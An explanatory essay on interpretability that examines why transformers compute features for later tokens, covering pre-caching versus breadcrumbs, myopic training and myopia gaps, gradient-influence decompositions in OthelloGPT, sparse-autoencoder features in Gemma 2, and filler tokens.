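# Features that transformers compute for later tokens, and how interpretability should treat them

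## What does it mean to compute something for a later position?

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in a text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. A program then picks one piece, appends it, and runs the network again. Researchers who look inside these networks often find information that doesn't help predict the next piece of text but could help predict a later one. Sometimes the network uses this information later, and sometimes the text goes another way and the information is never used. Features that carry such information are a problem for interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network computes and why. They can arise because of the way a transformer passes information along a text.

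### Tokens, positions and layers

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a position in the sequence, and the model runs one column of computation per position. Each column starts with the token's embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token, and updates it through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 2 7B and 80 in Llama 3 70B). The vector at a position after a given layer is its hidden state. Because each layer adds to this vector rather than replacing it, researchers also call it the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

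A feature is a direction in the hidden state that represents some property of the text or of what may follow. Its strength is the inner product of that direction, *w*, and the hidden state, *r*.

Each transformer layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which then transforms each position on its own. In the attention step, each position produces a query, a key and a value from its hidden state. The better one position's query matches another's key, the more of the other position's value the layer copies into the first. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe a layer as a "read" followed by a "compute". Attention in a language model is causal, meaning that a position can read only from itself and earlier positions, so its hidden state does not depend on later tokens.

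Each hidden state both feeds the prediction of the next token and supplies the keys and values that every later position reads, as Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) point out in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*. When they gave these two roles separate slots in the sequence, the loss (which is lower when the model gives more probability to the actual next token) fell from 2.458 to 2.390 in their largest model. A control with the same extra computation but no separation reached only 2.410, so the two roles do seem to interfere with each other.

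### Why slow computations have to start early

Write r(i, k) for the hidden state at position i after layer k. In the notation of Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, slightly simplified, each layer computes

r(i, k) = F_k( r(1, k−1), r(2, k−1), …, r(i, k−1) ).

Layer k can read only the outputs of layer k−1 at its own and earlier positions. If one position needs ten layers to compute a result, later positions can read it only from layer eleven upward. Attention thus carries information only from lower layers to higher ones, as Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) stress in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*. Information can return to the lower layers only through the output token, which becomes the input at the next position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that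 token carries at most about 17 bits per step.

Suppose a 32-layer model must answer a question about something mentioned earlier in the text. With invented numbers, say it needs 16 layers to understand the question, 12 to derive the relevant fact from the earlier mention, and 8 to combine the two into an answer. If the model derives the fact at the earlier position, the fact is ready after layer 12, the model understands the question after layer 16, and the answer is complete by layer 24. If it waits to derive the fact until it understands the question, the three stages run in sequence and need 36 layers, more than the model has. The model therefore has to derive the fact before the text shows whether it will be needed. A speculative feature is one that is useful only if later text calls for it.

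Real models do run out of layers in this way. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where a model must get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon typically became readable at the word "Imagine" in the early layers, and the final answer emerged at the last token in later layers. For prompts that a model had answered wrongly, they then copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and continued the run, effectively giving the model extra layers. For up to 66% of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This figure is an upper limit because it counts a prompt as corrected if any choice worked. The timing evidence is mixed. Intermediate answers such as Lennon appeared later in failed cases than in successful ones for four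 of the six models, but slightly earlier for the other two.

How far up the layers later positions keep reading from earlier ones depends on the task. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions barely changed the computation at later ones, apart from a few layers at the very top. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked models for the capital of Italy and swapped in the hidden state of "France" from another prompt. The swap changed the answer to Paris unless it was made in roughly the top third of the layers, where the models still answered Rome. On small sums, however, scrambling earlier hidden states was harmless only in the top tenth of the layers.

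The transformer architecture allows upper layers to be useful to later positions. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) trained models with one tower of layers for storing context and another, with its own weights, for predicting the next token. The prediction tower relied mostly on the late layers of the storage tower, and restricting it to early layers hurt performance 2.5 to 5.4 times as much as restricting it to late ones. In an ordinary transformer, the top layers are probably less useful to later positions because they are turning the hidden state into a next-token prediction.

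### A city and several possible questions

One short story in *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) takes place "in the lively city of Valencia" and features a veterinarian called Christopher. A single question follows the story and may ask for the city, the character's name or the character's job. Suppose it might also ask for the country. The table sorts some things a model might compute at the token "Valencia", where the next token is a comma. Its entries illustrate the logic and were not measured.

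| Computed at "Valencia" | Helps predict the comma | Helps if the question asks for the city | Helps if it asks for the country | Helps if it asks for the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opening phrase is complete | Yes | No | No | No |
| This token names a city | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Valencia is in Spain | No | No | Yes | No |
| Valencia is on the coast | No | No | No | No |

The hidden state at "Valencia" is the same whichever question follows, because causal attention gives it no access to the question. The Spain feature is essential if the question is about the country, but the features in the last two rows go unused in this text if it is about the veterinarian's name. The feature "this token names a city" is different because it helps predict the comma and may also help later.

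Variengien and Winsor's main experiment comes close to testing this. They ran a model on a prompt that ended with a question about the city in a story. They then took the hidden state from the middle layers at the last position and inserted it at the last position of a second prompt, which had a different story and a different question. The model named the city in the second story, so the hidden states of that story had already held the answer to a question that was not in their own prompt. In 98 of 106 pairings of model and task, the right answer kept more than 70% of its original probability. In the simplest of these tasks, though, the answer is a word already in the story, so the earlier positions need not have computed much.

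Facts that the text leaves unstated are stronger evidence. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They converted the hidden state at the subject's last token into a ranked list of vocabulary items and counted how many of the top 50 were words associated with the subject. In the middle and upper layers, the share approached half. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. The tokens' initial embeddings scored much lower, so the layers had added information about the subject. Attention heads in higher layers then extracted the one attribute needed to complete the prompt, and everything else on the list went unused in that text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, offer an intuition for this, which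 is that training favors a hidden state "suitable for addressing any future possible context or question".

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), by contrast, found that eight components of a small model could be enough to produce a given next token, and concluded that the rest were not holding work for later tokens. The test kept only the components behind the prediction at one position and compared the damage with that from keeping an equally small random set. The damage was the same on each of the next 512 tokens. But both versions delete nearly everything at that position, so we would also expect equal damage if the work for later tokens were spread across the many components that both removed.

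### The tools

A linear probe predicts a property from a hidden state using a weighted sum of the state's entries. Researchers fit the weights on hidden states from many texts where they already know the property, then test the probe on new texts. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable. A flexible enough probe can succeed by memorizing words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that researchers introduced control tasks for this reason, giving words random labels to measure how much a probe can memorize.

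Ablation means removing part of a model's computation and measuring how much worse the model does. For example, when Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject of the sentence, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%.

In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the hidden state during a run and check whether the output changes to match. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports shifting a model's internal representation of an object's location and then asking the model where the object was. The answer followed the shift in all 100 trials for "above" but only 5 of 100 for "behind".

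Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from a run on a different text, as in the swap of France for Italy. The model itself produced the inserted state, unlike the state that results from an arbitrary push or a deletion.

Sparse autoencoders help researchers find features without knowing in advance which ones to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a hidden state from a small number of active directions in a large dictionary. Researchers then try to name each direction by looking at the texts that activate it. A transcoder also uses a sparse set of features, but it reproduces a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. Transcoders can therefore replace part of the model, which makes them useful for building attribution graphs, maps of which features contributed to an output. Oskin objects that such tools add a second model, which researchers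 have to understand before they can use it to explain the first.

### Presence, use and origin

Three questions about a feature such as the location of a city are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence: whether the information is present in the hidden state, whether the model uses it in this text, and why training produced it.

Presence is the easiest to establish, but the result depends on the comparison. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes to nearly 40,000 place names, and in the largest Llama 2 model the probes accounted for about 91% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the exercise with static word vectors, which record only which words occur together and involve no processing of the text. These accounted for 50% to 59%. The transformer clearly holds more information about location, but much of what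 a probe finds can come from associations between words, without any computation that could be called preparation.

Showing that a model uses a feature requires an intervention. Gurnee and Tegmark caution that a successful probe does not show that a model relies on what the probe reads. A feature is causally used if changing it changes the model's output at some position. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes evidence that models use the location of cities in this sense. Pushing hidden states away from a city's true coordinates made models markedly worse at naming its country. By contrast, in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), a direction for "authority" remained almost perfectly decodable when carried over from one set of facts to another (0.995 or better on a scale where 1 is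 perfect and 0.5 is chance), yet intervening with it had an effect of at most 0.038. Whether a speculative feature is used also depends on the continuation. Deleting the Spain feature would do nothing to a story that ends by asking for the veterinarian's name, but that result would not show whether the feature matters when the story ends by asking for the country.

Origin is the hardest of the three to settle because researchers have to study the training itself, while probes and interventions examine only the finished model. Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for the next token if some optimal next-token predictor could do without it. "Valencia is in Spain" plausibly qualifies at the comma. It might be there because training on later tokens rewarded it, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, or it might be a by-product of features that help predict the next token, which they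 call breadcrumbs.

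## Why does next-token training produce features that do not help the next token?

The next-token training loss covers a whole text, and the model uses the same weights at every position. Later positions also read from earlier ones, so an error late in a text can change what the model learns to compute near the beginning, even when that computation does not help predict the next token there.

### How a later loss reaches an earlier position

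Let ℓ(i) be the loss at position i, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text with n predictions, training minimizes the sum

L = ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(n).

At each step the training program computes the gradient of L, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight, and then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. To see which positions are responsible, Wu and colleagues imagine that each position i has its own copy of the weights. Write g(i, j) for the gradient of the loss at position j with respect to the copy at position i. For a text with three predictions, the full gradient is

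∇L = g(1,1) + g(2,2) + g(3,3) + g(1,2) + g(1,3) + g(2,3).

The terms g(1,1), g(2,2) and g(3,3) improve each position's prediction of its own next token. The other terms are off-diagonal. For example, g(1,3) changes the computation at position 1 to reduce the loss at position 3. Terms like g(3,1) are zero because causal attention prevents position 3 from affecting position 1.

Suppose a training text contains the story set in Valencia, followed by a question about which country the city is in. If the model gives "Spain" too low a probability, the loss at the end of the text sends a gradient back through attention to the column at "Valencia". The resulting update makes the model slightly more likely to compute a city's country when it reaches the city's name. The model then does this in other stories too, including those that end with a question about the veterinarian's name.

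This signal travels only through attention. During ordinary pretraining the text already exists, so a prediction at one position doesn't affect which token comes next. The LessWrong forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* concludes that training rewards computation that makes later predictions more accurate, but doesn't reward predicting tokens that would make the rest of the text easier to predict. The post adds that this argument is weaker when models train on model-written text.

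The off-diagonal terms are usually the smaller part of the gradient. Wu and colleagues measured both parts at successive checkpoints of the language model Pythia-410M, and the diagonal part was consistently larger. Monea and colleagues measured the ratio of the gradient from the loss k tokens ahead to the gradient from the immediate loss, for distances up to 512 tokens. In their model, which has separate slots for storing context and predicting, the ratio at every distance was higher in the storage slot than at a position in an ordinary transformer, and lower in the prediction slot. So training does divide the two kinds of work between different places when the architecture allows it. But the size of a gradient doesn't determine how many features it produces, because even a small gradient can produce a feature if nothing opposes it.

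### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and myopic training

Wu and colleagues define pre-caching as "deliberately" computing and storing features that are likely to be useful later, even if they are irrelevant to the present prediction. The quotation marks are theirs, and the definition requires no intention on the model's part, since the off-diagonal gradients are enough to produce such features. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that most help the present prediction are instead also the most helpful for later predictions, so later positions benefit from work the model would have done anyway.

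One commenter on the LessWrong post compared pre-caching to speculative execution, in which a computer processor predicts which instructions a program will need, runs them early, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. A transformer similarly computes things at one position that may turn out not to be useful for later tokens. With unlimited capacity, a model could prepare for later tokens without making its next prediction worse, but a real model has a limited number of layers and a limited hidden state, so preparing for later tokens can compete with predicting the next one.

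Myopic training removes the off-diagonal terms. Later positions still read from earlier ones, but the gradient calculation treats the earlier hidden states as constants. No gradient from the loss at position j flows through the hidden state at position i, so training does not push that state to become more useful to position j. The loss at position j still changes the weights that all positions share, including those that control how position j reads from position i, because Wu and colleagues count the weights that turn an earlier hidden state into keys and values as belonging to the later position. Training can thus teach a myopic model to use breadcrumbs well, but it does not optimize them for later positions.

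More formally, let ℓ(i; a, b) be the loss at position i when all earlier positions use weights a and position i uses weights b. The weights θ′ are myopic if

θ′ minimizes ℓ(1; θ′, b) + ℓ(2; θ′, b) + … + ℓ(n; θ′, b) over all choices of b.

Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, myopic training reaches weights that no others would beat at predicting the next token on average, with the past held fixed. One condition is that the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a single bowl. A real transformer's loss isn't strongly convex, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee what it does in practice.

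The myopia gap is how much higher a myopic model's loss is than that of a normally trained model. A gap near zero means that breadcrumbs are enough for the given architecture and data, while a large gap means that the model needs pre-caching to do well.

A model can also do a lot of pre-caching when the gap is small. The gap combines a myopic model's gain at the present position from ignoring the future with its loss at later positions from having prepared nothing for them. If both are large, they can nearly cancel. Wu and colleagues therefore use a second measure, the local myopia bonus. They freeze a normally trained model, give a second model access to its earlier hidden states, and train the second model only to predict the next token. The second model's improvement over the first estimates how much next-token accuracy the first gives up to help later positions.

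### A value that is almost never needed

To find out whether transformers pre-cache when a task demands it, Wu and colleagues built one in which breadcrumbs cannot help. Each position n receives a random number x(n), drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a switch z(n), which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The model must output

y(n) = x(n), if z(n) = 0

y(n) = sin(10·x(n−1)) + sin(10·x(n−2)) + … + sin(10·x(n−10)), if z(n) = 1.

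The value sin(10·x(n)) does not affect the answer at position n. It affects the answer at each of the next ten positions only if the switch there is on. The switches are independent, so the inputs at position n do not indicate whether any later position will use the value. The probability that none will is (1−p)^10, or about 0.90 at p = 0.01. It is higher near the end of a sequence, where fewer than ten positions remain.

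The models had only two layers. An efficient solution is to compute sin(10·x(n)) at every position in the first layer, then read the ten previous sines and add them up in the second. Without pre-caching, the second layer has to read ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines in a single feed-forward block, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

| p | Chance that a value is never needed | Loss, normal training | Loss, myopic training |
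|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The table gives losses divided by p, so that they reflect performance on the positions that need the sum, however rare these are. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26 when every position needs the sum. The myopic model did no better than that at p = 1 and only slightly better than 1.26 at the other settings. The normally trained models came close to solving the task at every setting.

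The most striking result is that training still produced the computation at p = 0.01, where the value went unused nine times out of ten. Before the division by p, the normal model's loss was about 0.001 and the myopic model's about 0.011, so computing the value reduced average loss by only about 0.01. But the model has little else to do in this task. Copying x(n) is easy, and a hidden state of 128 numbers has plenty of room for one sine. In a language model, a feature that is needed equally rarely may have to compete with many features that are more useful.

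Linear probes confirmed that the normally trained models were using the efficient solution. The probes could not have computed the sine from x themselves, because the correlation between x and sin(10x) is below 10^−20. At the input, the hidden state was correlated only with x(n). After the first layer, it also held sin(10·x(n)), but none of the sines from earlier positions. After the second layer, it also held the sines from the ten previous positions, all along a single direction that stored their sum. The position's own sine remained in a different direction, although there were no more layers to use it.

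Multiplication is a less artificial example. Wu and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to multiply numbers written digit by digit and padded with zeros to the same length. Padding zeros are easy to predict, so any further computation at their positions can only be for later tokens. When numbers of up to five digits were padded to ten digits instead of five, the normal model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers rose to 99%, while the myopic model's fell from 39% to 5%. The normal model seems to have used the extra positions as working space. Wu and colleagues attribute the myopic model's decline to the longer input, which made it harder for attention to find the relevant digits.

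These tasks show that training produces pre-caching when the task requires it. They provide little evidence about how often ordinary text requires it, and small language models have a much smaller myopia gap on ordinary text.

### Direct, pre-cached and shared signals

A third possible cause of features that don't help predict the next token is that the model uses the same weights at every position. A computation that is useful at one position therefore tends to run at others where it isn't. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. Myopic training doesn't prevent it, because a myopic model also uses the same weights at every position.

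To separate the three origins, they pick one hidden state, r(i, k), and sort the gradient by whether it passes through that state. Let ℓ*(j) be the loss at position j when the training program treats r(i, k) as a fixed number. Its value is the same as that of ℓ(j), but its gradient leaves out every path through r(i, k). The three parts are

direct = ∇ℓ(i) − ∇ℓ*(i)

pre-cached = the sum over all later positions j > i of [∇ℓ(j) − ∇ℓ*(j)]

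shared = the sum over all positions j of ∇ℓ*(j).

The direct, pre-cached and shared parts add up exactly to ∇L. The direct part comes from the usefulness of r(i, k) for predicting the next token, and the pre-cached part comes from its usefulness to later positions that read it through attention. The shared part is the rest of the gradient, which doesn't pass through r(i, k) but still changes it by changing the weights that compute r(i, k).

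The next step is to measure how much each part contributed to a particular feature. Rofin and colleagues first train a model to the end and fit a linear probe, which gives the feature's direction w. For a model with weights θ partway through training, they define the feature mismatch as

R(θ) = ½ · (w · r(i, k) under θ − w · r(i, k) under the final weights)².

This is zero once the feature has its final value. The influence of a gradient part G is the rate at which R changes when the weights move a small distance ε along G:

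influence(G) = dR(θ + εG)/dε, at ε = 0.

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive influence means that this part of the gradient is bringing the feature closer to its final form. Adding up the influences over all training steps gives a total for each of the three origins. Since the direction w is known only after training, measuring the influences requires training the model a second time from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. This takes too much compute for large models, so for those the researchers use a ratio, Q, which compares a feature's effect on later predictions with its effect on the next one.

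Rofin and colleagues first tried the approach on two toy tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. In Majority, each sequence has ten random tokens followed by ten chosen from the most frequent tokens so far. In Conditioned Majority, the second half is instead made up of the tokens that most often came right after "A" in the first half. Since the first ten tokens are random, no feature of the text can help predict them. The researchers looked for the features "the most frequent token so far" in Majority and "the preceding token is A" in Conditioned Majority.

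Myopic training removed pre-caching, and separate weights for the two halves removed sharing between them. In both tasks, the features were hardest to decode from the first half when both were removed, and restoring either one made them easier to decode. In Majority, the feature in the first half came mostly from sharing, according to the influence measure. This changed at the tenth token, where the feature starts to help predict the next token.

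Even without pre-caching, myopic models solved Majority with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00, because a single attention head can count tokens without any preparation. On Conditioned Majority they reached only 0.76, while normally trained models reached 0.99 to 1.00. In the intended solution to that task, each position first records whether the token before it was "A", and a later position then finds the positions with that record. The record never helps predict the next token at the position that holds it, so myopic training does not encourage the circuit. The influence results for Conditioned Majority showed that pre-caching was clearly responsible for the record only when the two halves had separate weights. With shared weights there was no clear pattern, and Rofin and colleagues suspect that the model had found a shortcut.

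Language models use a similar circuit to copy from context. If "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier, the position of "Dursley" can record that the previous token was "Mr", and at a later "Mr" the model can use that record to predict "Dursley" again. In Kim's models, which have separate towers for storing context and predicting, previous tokens were recorded mainly in the storage tower. Disabling the three attention heads that recorded them most strongly raised the loss on tokens that could be copied from context by 0.095 to 0.202, compared with 0.007 to 0.020 for comparison heads. In ordinary text the previous token also helps predict the next one, so the record could be partly a breadcrumb. But the storage tower kept the record up to its top layer, where a probe predicted the next token about as badly as a model that sees only the current token. This suggests that the record mostly served later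 positions.

### Board squares that do not affect the next move

The board game Othello is a richer test because researchers can work out exactly which facts matter for the next token. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it encloses a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the player then turns the enclosed discs over. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained only on lists of moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that each move in the training games was chosen at random from the legal ones, so the model has no strategy to learn and only has to work out which moves are legal. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the model, reports that its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

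The legal moves in Othello depend on the board, but usually not on the color of every disc. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on small artificial tasks in which the right answer depended only on the state of the board, then tested how the models generalized to new games. The models tended to generalize according to the set of legal next moves instead of the full board. This suggests that they disregard differences in disc color that don't affect the next move.

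Rofin and colleagues tested this in their own six-layer OthelloGPT. They called an occupied square useful if changing the color of its disc would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. Linear probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones in every layer, and the gap grew in later layers. The probes still recovered useless squares better than chance. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total influence of each part of the gradient.

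| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct signal accounts for much of the difference between useful and useless squares. It clearly helped build the representation of useful squares, but its influence on useless squares was indistinguishable from zero. The representation of useless squares comes from the other two parts, apparently more from sharing than from pre-caching. This fits both earlier findings. The board is decodable because training rewards tracking it in several ways, and the squares that matter for the next move are clearer because the direct signal also contributes to them.

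The numbers are fairly uncertain. They come from a single training run, so the intervals don't reflect differences between runs. To save computation, the researchers measured influence only for the 16 central squares and only at every fourth move. The direct part also seemed to lose importance relative to the pre-cached part during a game, but Rofin and colleagues consider these results too noisy for firm conclusions.

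### Why a useless feature need not be a preparation

Suppose the disc on square D3 affects which moves are legal at move 21 but not at move 20. The model needs to track D3 at move 21, and the weights that do so also run at move 20, so D3 will be decodable at move 20 even if no later position reads it from there. At move 21 the model may work out D3 again from the list of moves, in which case deleting the feature at move 20 would change nothing later in the game. To avoid computing D3 where it is useless, the model would first have to detect that it is useless, and training puts little pressure on the model to develop such a check if the extra feature does no harm.

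Similarly, a model may compute a feature in one text because it helps predict the next token in others. Some texts, such as addresses, put the country right after the city, so a model that computes "Spain" at "Valencia" will sometimes predict the next token better. After learning this, the model may also compute the country at "Valencia" in a story, where the next token is a comma. The feature could then look like preparation for a question about the country, although training on next tokens alone would have been enough to produce it. If a question about the country does come later, the model may still use the feature.

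A large shared part can still include preparation, because it covers every path that doesn't pass through the one hidden state under study. Suppose training rewards tracking D3 at move 30 because move 35 reads it from there. This is pre-caching at move 30, but it counts as shared when the hidden state under study is at move 20. If a later position reads D3 from a lower layer at move 20, that also counts as shared, because the path bypasses r(i, k). This may explain why removing pre-caching damaged OthelloGPT so much even though its measured influence was so small. The myopic version trained less stably, never matched the normal model's performance and represented the board much less clearly.

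## How much do language models prepare for later tokens?

Wu and colleagues designed their sine task so that breadcrumbs could not help. Breadcrumbs can help in ordinary text, because much of what helps a model predict one word, such as the topic or the sentence's grammar, also helps it predict the words that follow. A model might therefore predict text almost as well without preparing for later tokens. The myopia gap estimates how much worse its predictions would be without that preparation.

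### Myopia gaps on text

Wu and colleagues made the first measurements in 2024 using GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. They trained versions of it from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each. The versions differed in what each position could read from earlier positions.

| Model | What a position reads from earlier ones | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Hidden states trained for present and later predictions | 3.28 |
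| Myopic | Hidden states trained only for their own next token | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | Hidden states of the finished normal model | 3.26 |
| No access | Nothing | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 3.40 − 3.28 = 0.12, which means that the myopic model typically gave the correct next token a probability about 11% lower than the normal model did. The last row shows that reading from earlier positions lowered the normal model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model got 1.93 of that, or 94%, from breadcrumbs alone, since its training never rewarded a hidden state for being useful later.

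The locally myopic model, which has no need to prepare anything for later tokens, beat the normal model by only 0.02, so the normal model seems to give up little next-token accuracy to help later positions. This suggests that pre-caching does not have large harms and benefits that nearly cancel. The 0.02 is a minimum, because the locally myopic model might have gained more with better training.

The myopic model did slightly better than the normal one at the start of a text, where there is little to read from earlier positions, but worse after that. The training passages were only 64 tokens long, so training could not reward preparation for anything further away. Longer passages might produce a larger gap.

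Wu and colleagues compared eight sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, to find out whether larger models prepare more. They didn't have enough data to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from Pythia's published weights and trained each model further, either normally or myopically. The gap between the two versions grew with size from 70 million parameters upward. The published weights came from normal training, so the myopic models may have kept some of their original pre-caching, in which case the true gaps are larger. These models are all far smaller than current ones, so applying the trend to current models is an extrapolation.

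Preparing for later tokens may become more useful in larger models without interfering more with predicting the next one. When Monea and colleagues gave models separate slots for storing context and for predicting, the loss fell by 0.042 in their smallest model (53 million parameters) and by 0.068 in their largest (1.7 billion). The gain from a control with the same extra computation but no separation also grew with size, and separation beat the control by 0.019 to 0.021 at all five sizes. This difference is close to the 0.02 from GPT-2 small, although the two experiments measure different things.

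### Why the gap on children's stories is so much larger

Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in a much smaller model, a four-layer transformer they trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Over ten runs, the average loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with normal training. That gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap for GPT-2 small, even though the Pythia trend suggests that smaller models should have smaller gaps.

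The two groups cut the gradient in different places, which probably explains part of the difference. Wu and colleagues cut it at the hidden state, so the loss at a later position can still train the weights that turn that state into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues cut it after the keys and values, so those weights learn only from each position's attention to itself and aren't trained to extract what later positions need. This makes the model worse at using breadcrumbs as well as at preparing, which would widen the gap.

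This explanation is an inference from comparing the two methods, and neither group tested it. The experiments also differ in text, model size and training length (only 1,000 steps for TinyStories), and any of these could affect the results. Still, 0.76 is probably too high an estimate of the effect of pre-caching alone.

The TinyStories models also suggest what pre-caching is for. Linear probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from the normal and myopic models, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching. The exception was a feature for a token's position in the original story. Each training text was a 64-token excerpt from a random point in a story, so the model had to infer that position from the content. In the middle two layers, the pre-cached part of the gradient contributed more to this feature than the direct part. This is plausible, since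 judging whether a story is beginning or ending takes evidence from many words.

### Features with delayed effects

Myopia gaps describe whole models. To look for individual features that mainly affect later predictions, Rofin and colleagues remove a feature at one position and compare the model's predictions with and without it. Let D(j) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions at position j, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ. For a feature removed at position i,

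Q = [ D(i+1) + D(i+2) + … + D(n) ] / D(i),

where n is the end of a window of about ten tokens. If Q is 3, removing the feature changes the later predictions, added together, three times as much as it changes the next one.

They calculated Q for the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. For each feature, they collected texts that activated it strongly, removed the feature at the token where it was strongest, and averaged Q over the texts. They then dropped features whose removal had little effect on any prediction, which left 14,565.

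The examples they give from the middle of the distribution all have a Q below 1, so removing one of these features changes the next prediction more than it changes all later predictions in the window combined. But Q ranges from 0.002 to about 13,711 overall. According to automatically generated descriptions, the feature with the highest Q responds to class and method definitions in code, and others near the top respond to function calls and colons. Features near the bottom include one for the article "An" and one for French pronouns, but also several for code.

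Features related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure were more common at both ends of the range of Q. Rofin and colleagues modeled Q as log-normal and estimated that one standard deviation multiplies or divides it by about 5.1 for these formal features and 3.4 for the others. They suggest that formal text needs pre-caching because a model has to keep track of its structure. An opening bracket, for example, affects what can come many tokens later. Adding high-Q features to Gemma's hidden state during generation also led it to produce more code and punctuation than average, while adding low-Q features did not.

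Some extreme values of Q may arise because Q is a ratio. In code the next token is often nearly certain, so removing a feature hardly changes the prediction, and the denominator is close to zero. For example, a feature that changed the next prediction by 0.00001 and later ones by a total of 0.1 would have a Q of 10,000. The filter for weak features wouldn't remove it, because the filter is based on total effect. If the later tokens are the nearly certain ones, Q will be tiny. The predictability of code could therefore give formal features both very high and very low values of Q, even if the model prepared no more in code than in prose.

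Q also depends on which text comes next. Each text has only one continuation, so a speculative feature that would matter in a different continuation may appear to have no delayed effect. The window misses effects that come more than about ten tokens later. If the feature is also active at neighboring tokens, later positions may read it from there, so removing it at one token understates its importance.

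Finally, Q is a local estimate. Rofin and colleagues show that it approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, but only near the final weights and assuming that the model fits its data perfectly. Q does not measure what caused the feature to form earlier in training, and it leaves out circuit sharing.

### Preparing for a token without predicting it

Look-ahead means that a hidden state contains information about tokens beyond the next one. Wu and colleagues proposed pre-caching as a possible explanation. If pre-caching is the explanation, high-Q features should be especially useful for predicting later tokens.

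Rofin and colleagues tested this by training linear maps to predict tokens up to five steps further ahead from Gemma's hidden state. They then measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions the maps relied on most. High-Q features aligned less closely than low-Q ones at every distance. So the features that contributed most to look-ahead tended to be those that mainly affect the next prediction, which the researchers consider strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

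This is less surprising if we distinguish preparing for a token from predicting it. The feature "Valencia is in Spain" helps if a question about the country comes later, but it doesn't make "Spain" likely to be the fourth token from now, so it is of little use to a map trained to predict the fourth token. The topic of a sentence, by contrast, helps predict both the next token and the fourth.

The result therefore supports breadcrumbs as an explanation of look-ahead, since much of what a hidden state reveals about later tokens seems to be a by-product of predicting the next one. It is much weaker evidence about whether later positions also use features that training built for them, because such features need not predict any particular token. The result is also a correlation across thousands of features, so a few of them could still exist to represent a specific later word. The problems with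 Q apply here too.

### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, placed between a question and its answer. Like the padding zeros in the multiplication task, they are easy to predict, so any useful computation beyond that prediction at their positions must be for later tokens. Researchers can therefore use filler to look for such computation in models that are too large to retrain myopically.

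Language models from before 2024 did not benefit from filler tokens. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve* that many newer models do. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, filler raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%.

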